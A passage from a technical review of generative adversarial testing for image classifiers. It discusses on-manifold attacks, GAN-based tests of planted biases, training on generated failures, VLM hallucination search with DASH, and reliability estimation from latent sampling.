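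Other researchers dispute the view that ordinary adversarial examples are off-manifold accidents. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) cites a 2019 finding by Ilyas and colleagues that models can learn from adversarial perturbations as if they were useful features. If so, the split between meaningful changes and noise is less clear than the geometry suggests.

Experimental evidence supports the geometric distinction between on-manifold and off-manifold examples. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) describes an experiment that forced attacks to stay on or off an approximate manifold. The off-manifold examples were much closer to the original image, while the on-manifold changes had visible meaning, such as a plane turning into a bird. Changes like that may also change the correct label. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold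 Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that adversarial training concentrates on off-manifold directions and ignores on-manifold failures, so models protected against pixel attacks still need manifold-based tests.

### Biases planted in ImageNet classifiers

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) make the boldest claim. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, they say they can find faults that no existing method could. They generate test images with BigGAN, a GAN that produces 512 × 512 pixel images of ImageNet classes. To test whether a classifier confuses wolves with huskies, the program generates an image of a wolf that the classifier labels correctly. It then uses gradients to adjust the outputs of the first six of the GAN's 18 layers until the classifier confidently labels the image "husky". Each test takes about 48 seconds.

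Dunn and colleagues planted eight biases by further training classifiers on several hundred hand-picked photographs each. One classifier, for example, learned to separate palaces from castles by the sky. They then generated 100 tests in each direction and counted those in which the planted cue had visibly changed.

| Classes | Planted cue | First class to second | Second class to first |
|---|---|---|---|
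| Wolf, husky | Snow or grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace, castle | Clear or cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Screen, monitor | Switched on or off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver, ballpoint pen | Direction of slope | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug, cup | Handle on the right or left | 15% | 16% |
| Alp, volcano | Strong or weak colour | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd, golden retriever | Tongue in or out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange, lemon | Leaves or no leaves | 69% | 11% |

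The last row shows how a generator can hide a fault. Dunn and colleagues think the 11% is low because BigGAN seldom generates lemons surrounded by leaves.

The researchers judged the images themselves and knew which cue to look for. The percentages also lack a baseline from classifiers without the bias. If volcanoes in ImageNet are less colourful than alps, a search for "volcano" might remove colour from a picture whatever the classifier has learned. The study partly checks this by running the same class pairs on an unaltered classifier, EfficientNet-B4. This produced at least 200 failures per pair, which did not follow simple cues like the planted ones, but the study does not report comparable percentages.

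A pixel attack can't put clouds in a sky or make a dog stick out its tongue without exceeding its limit on changes, but ordinary photographs can reveal these biases if someone knows which ones to collect. Dunn and colleagues confirmed each bias with two small sets of real photographs, one with the usual pairing of class and cue and one with the reverse, so "undetectable" is too strong. The generated tests are valuable because they can suggest which photographs to collect.

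They also checked whether their GAN tests expose the same faults as pixel attacks. If so, training that protects a model against pixel attacks should also help it on the GAN tests. They took tests of both kinds that had fooled EfficientNet-B4 and gave them to two ResNet50 classifiers trained this way. The classifiers got 56% and 53% of the pixel tests right, but only 27% and 24% of the GAN tests. The gap was smaller on tests that had fooled an ordinary ResNet50, where they got 36% and 32% of the pixel tests right and 25% and 22% of the GAN tests.

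Some of the gap comes from incorrect labels. In the group's earlier experiments, people judged that only about 80% of such GAN tests kept their label, so even a perfect classifier would appear to get about a fifth of them wrong. The GAN also makes much larger changes, which may make the images harder for any model. The results still suggest that the two methods find different weaknesses. For methods other than pixel attacks, however, Dunn and colleagues rely on a literature review instead of running a comparison. They also don't compare their tests with a held-out set that takes the same resources to build.

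### Training on generated failures

If generated failures reveal real faults, training on them should raise accuracy on real data. Stutz and colleagues tested this by searching for a failure near each training image's position in latent space and training on the result. Test error fell considerably on FONTS, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller but still clear on EMNIST, and it shrank further on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the VAE-GANs fit the data less well.

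They then searched over shifts, shears, scalings and rotations instead of the learned manifold. This restored the gain on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST and did better than applying the same transformations at random. Searching for failures therefore helped, but on these datasets the tester could do it with transformations known in advance.

The dependence on the generator isn't limited to images. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) reports that attacks through a VAE vary more between datasets than traditional attacks do, because they depend on how well the VAE fits. It also uses a stricter count of success, which leaves out any altered record that looks like an outlier:

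in-distribution success = attack success × (1 − outlier rate)

An attack that succeeds 80% of the time and produces 25% outliers scores 60%. Image studies could report the same metric, although an in-distribution image can still have the wrong label.

Results are more favourable for detectors of AI-generated pictures. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) describes a search for starting noise that makes a diffusion model produce pictures that fool a detector. Training on these pictures brought average accuracy on GenImage, a public benchmark, to 94.63%. Training on pixel attacks also helped, but considerably less. This is an unusually easy case for the method, because AI-generated pictures are what such a detector has to recognise. A digit classifier's real inputs come from pens and cameras, so failures found on generated digits may not occur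 on real ones.

Neither experiment compares generated failures with the same effort spent on labelling new real data, which is the alternative most developers have.

### Finding the same failure in real photographs

The most direct check is to look for real inputs that cause the same error. *DASH* (2025) builds this into the method. It tests vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, for a particular mistake, which is saying that an object is present when it isn't. The procedure has four steps:

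1. Adjust a diffusion model's latent variables until it produces an image for which the model says it can see, say, a dining table, while a separate object detector finds none.
2. Use that image as a query to find similar real images in ReLAION-5B, a very large collection from the web, and keep those that cause the same mistake.
3. Retrieve more real images similar to the ones kept, and check whether the mistake recurs.
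4. Group the successful images into clusters with similar content.

The method uses generated images only to guide the search, and the failures it reports are real photographs. The clusters also give a rough count of distinct weaknesses, which a plain list of failures does not. The main weakness is the object detector, because a table it overlooks would count as the model's mistake. A second version of the method starts from search phrases written by a language model and uses no generated images in the first step. Comparing what the two versions find with equal resources would measure how much the latent search contributes.

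The same approach would work for simpler classifiers. A tester could take each confirmed failure on a generated digit, find the most similar images among EMNIST's 280,000 real digits, and compare the model's error rate on those images with its overall error rate. Byun, Dola, Stutz and Dunn and their colleagues didn't do this in their experiments, nor did they monitor a deployed model to see whether the predicted failures occurred.

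### Estimating reliability from latent samples

Testers may also want to know how often a model will fail in use. Sampling the latent space gives a precise estimate, but it may differ from the failure rate on real data. The Minnesota group's random sampling on MNIST puts the failure rate between 0.20% and 0.24% with 95% confidence, about a quarter of the error on real validation images. More samples would narrow the interval without moving it towards the real figure.

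One could correct for a generator that draws some kinds of input too rarely. Divide the latent space into regions, and let wᵢ be the share of real inputs that fall in region i and fᵢ the failure rate there. The overall failure rate is then

Σ wᵢfᵢ, added up over the regions.

Suppose a model fails on 1% of plain sevens and 30% of crossed ones. If 5% of the sevens it will be given are crossed, it will fail on 2.45% of sevens. Testing with a generator that crosses only 0.5% of its sevens would give an estimate of about 1.15%. The tester can estimate how much weight to give each region by encoding unlabelled real inputs from the place where the model will be used. For the estimate to be accurate, the model must also fail as often on generated images from a region as on real ones, which is harder to achieve and takes labelled real data to check.

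The coverage and failure experiments by Byun et al., Dola et al., Stutz et al. and Dunn et al. do not attempt such an estimate. The closest measure they include is the Minnesota balance score, but a test suite could score well on it by having the right number of sevens, even if none of them were crossed.
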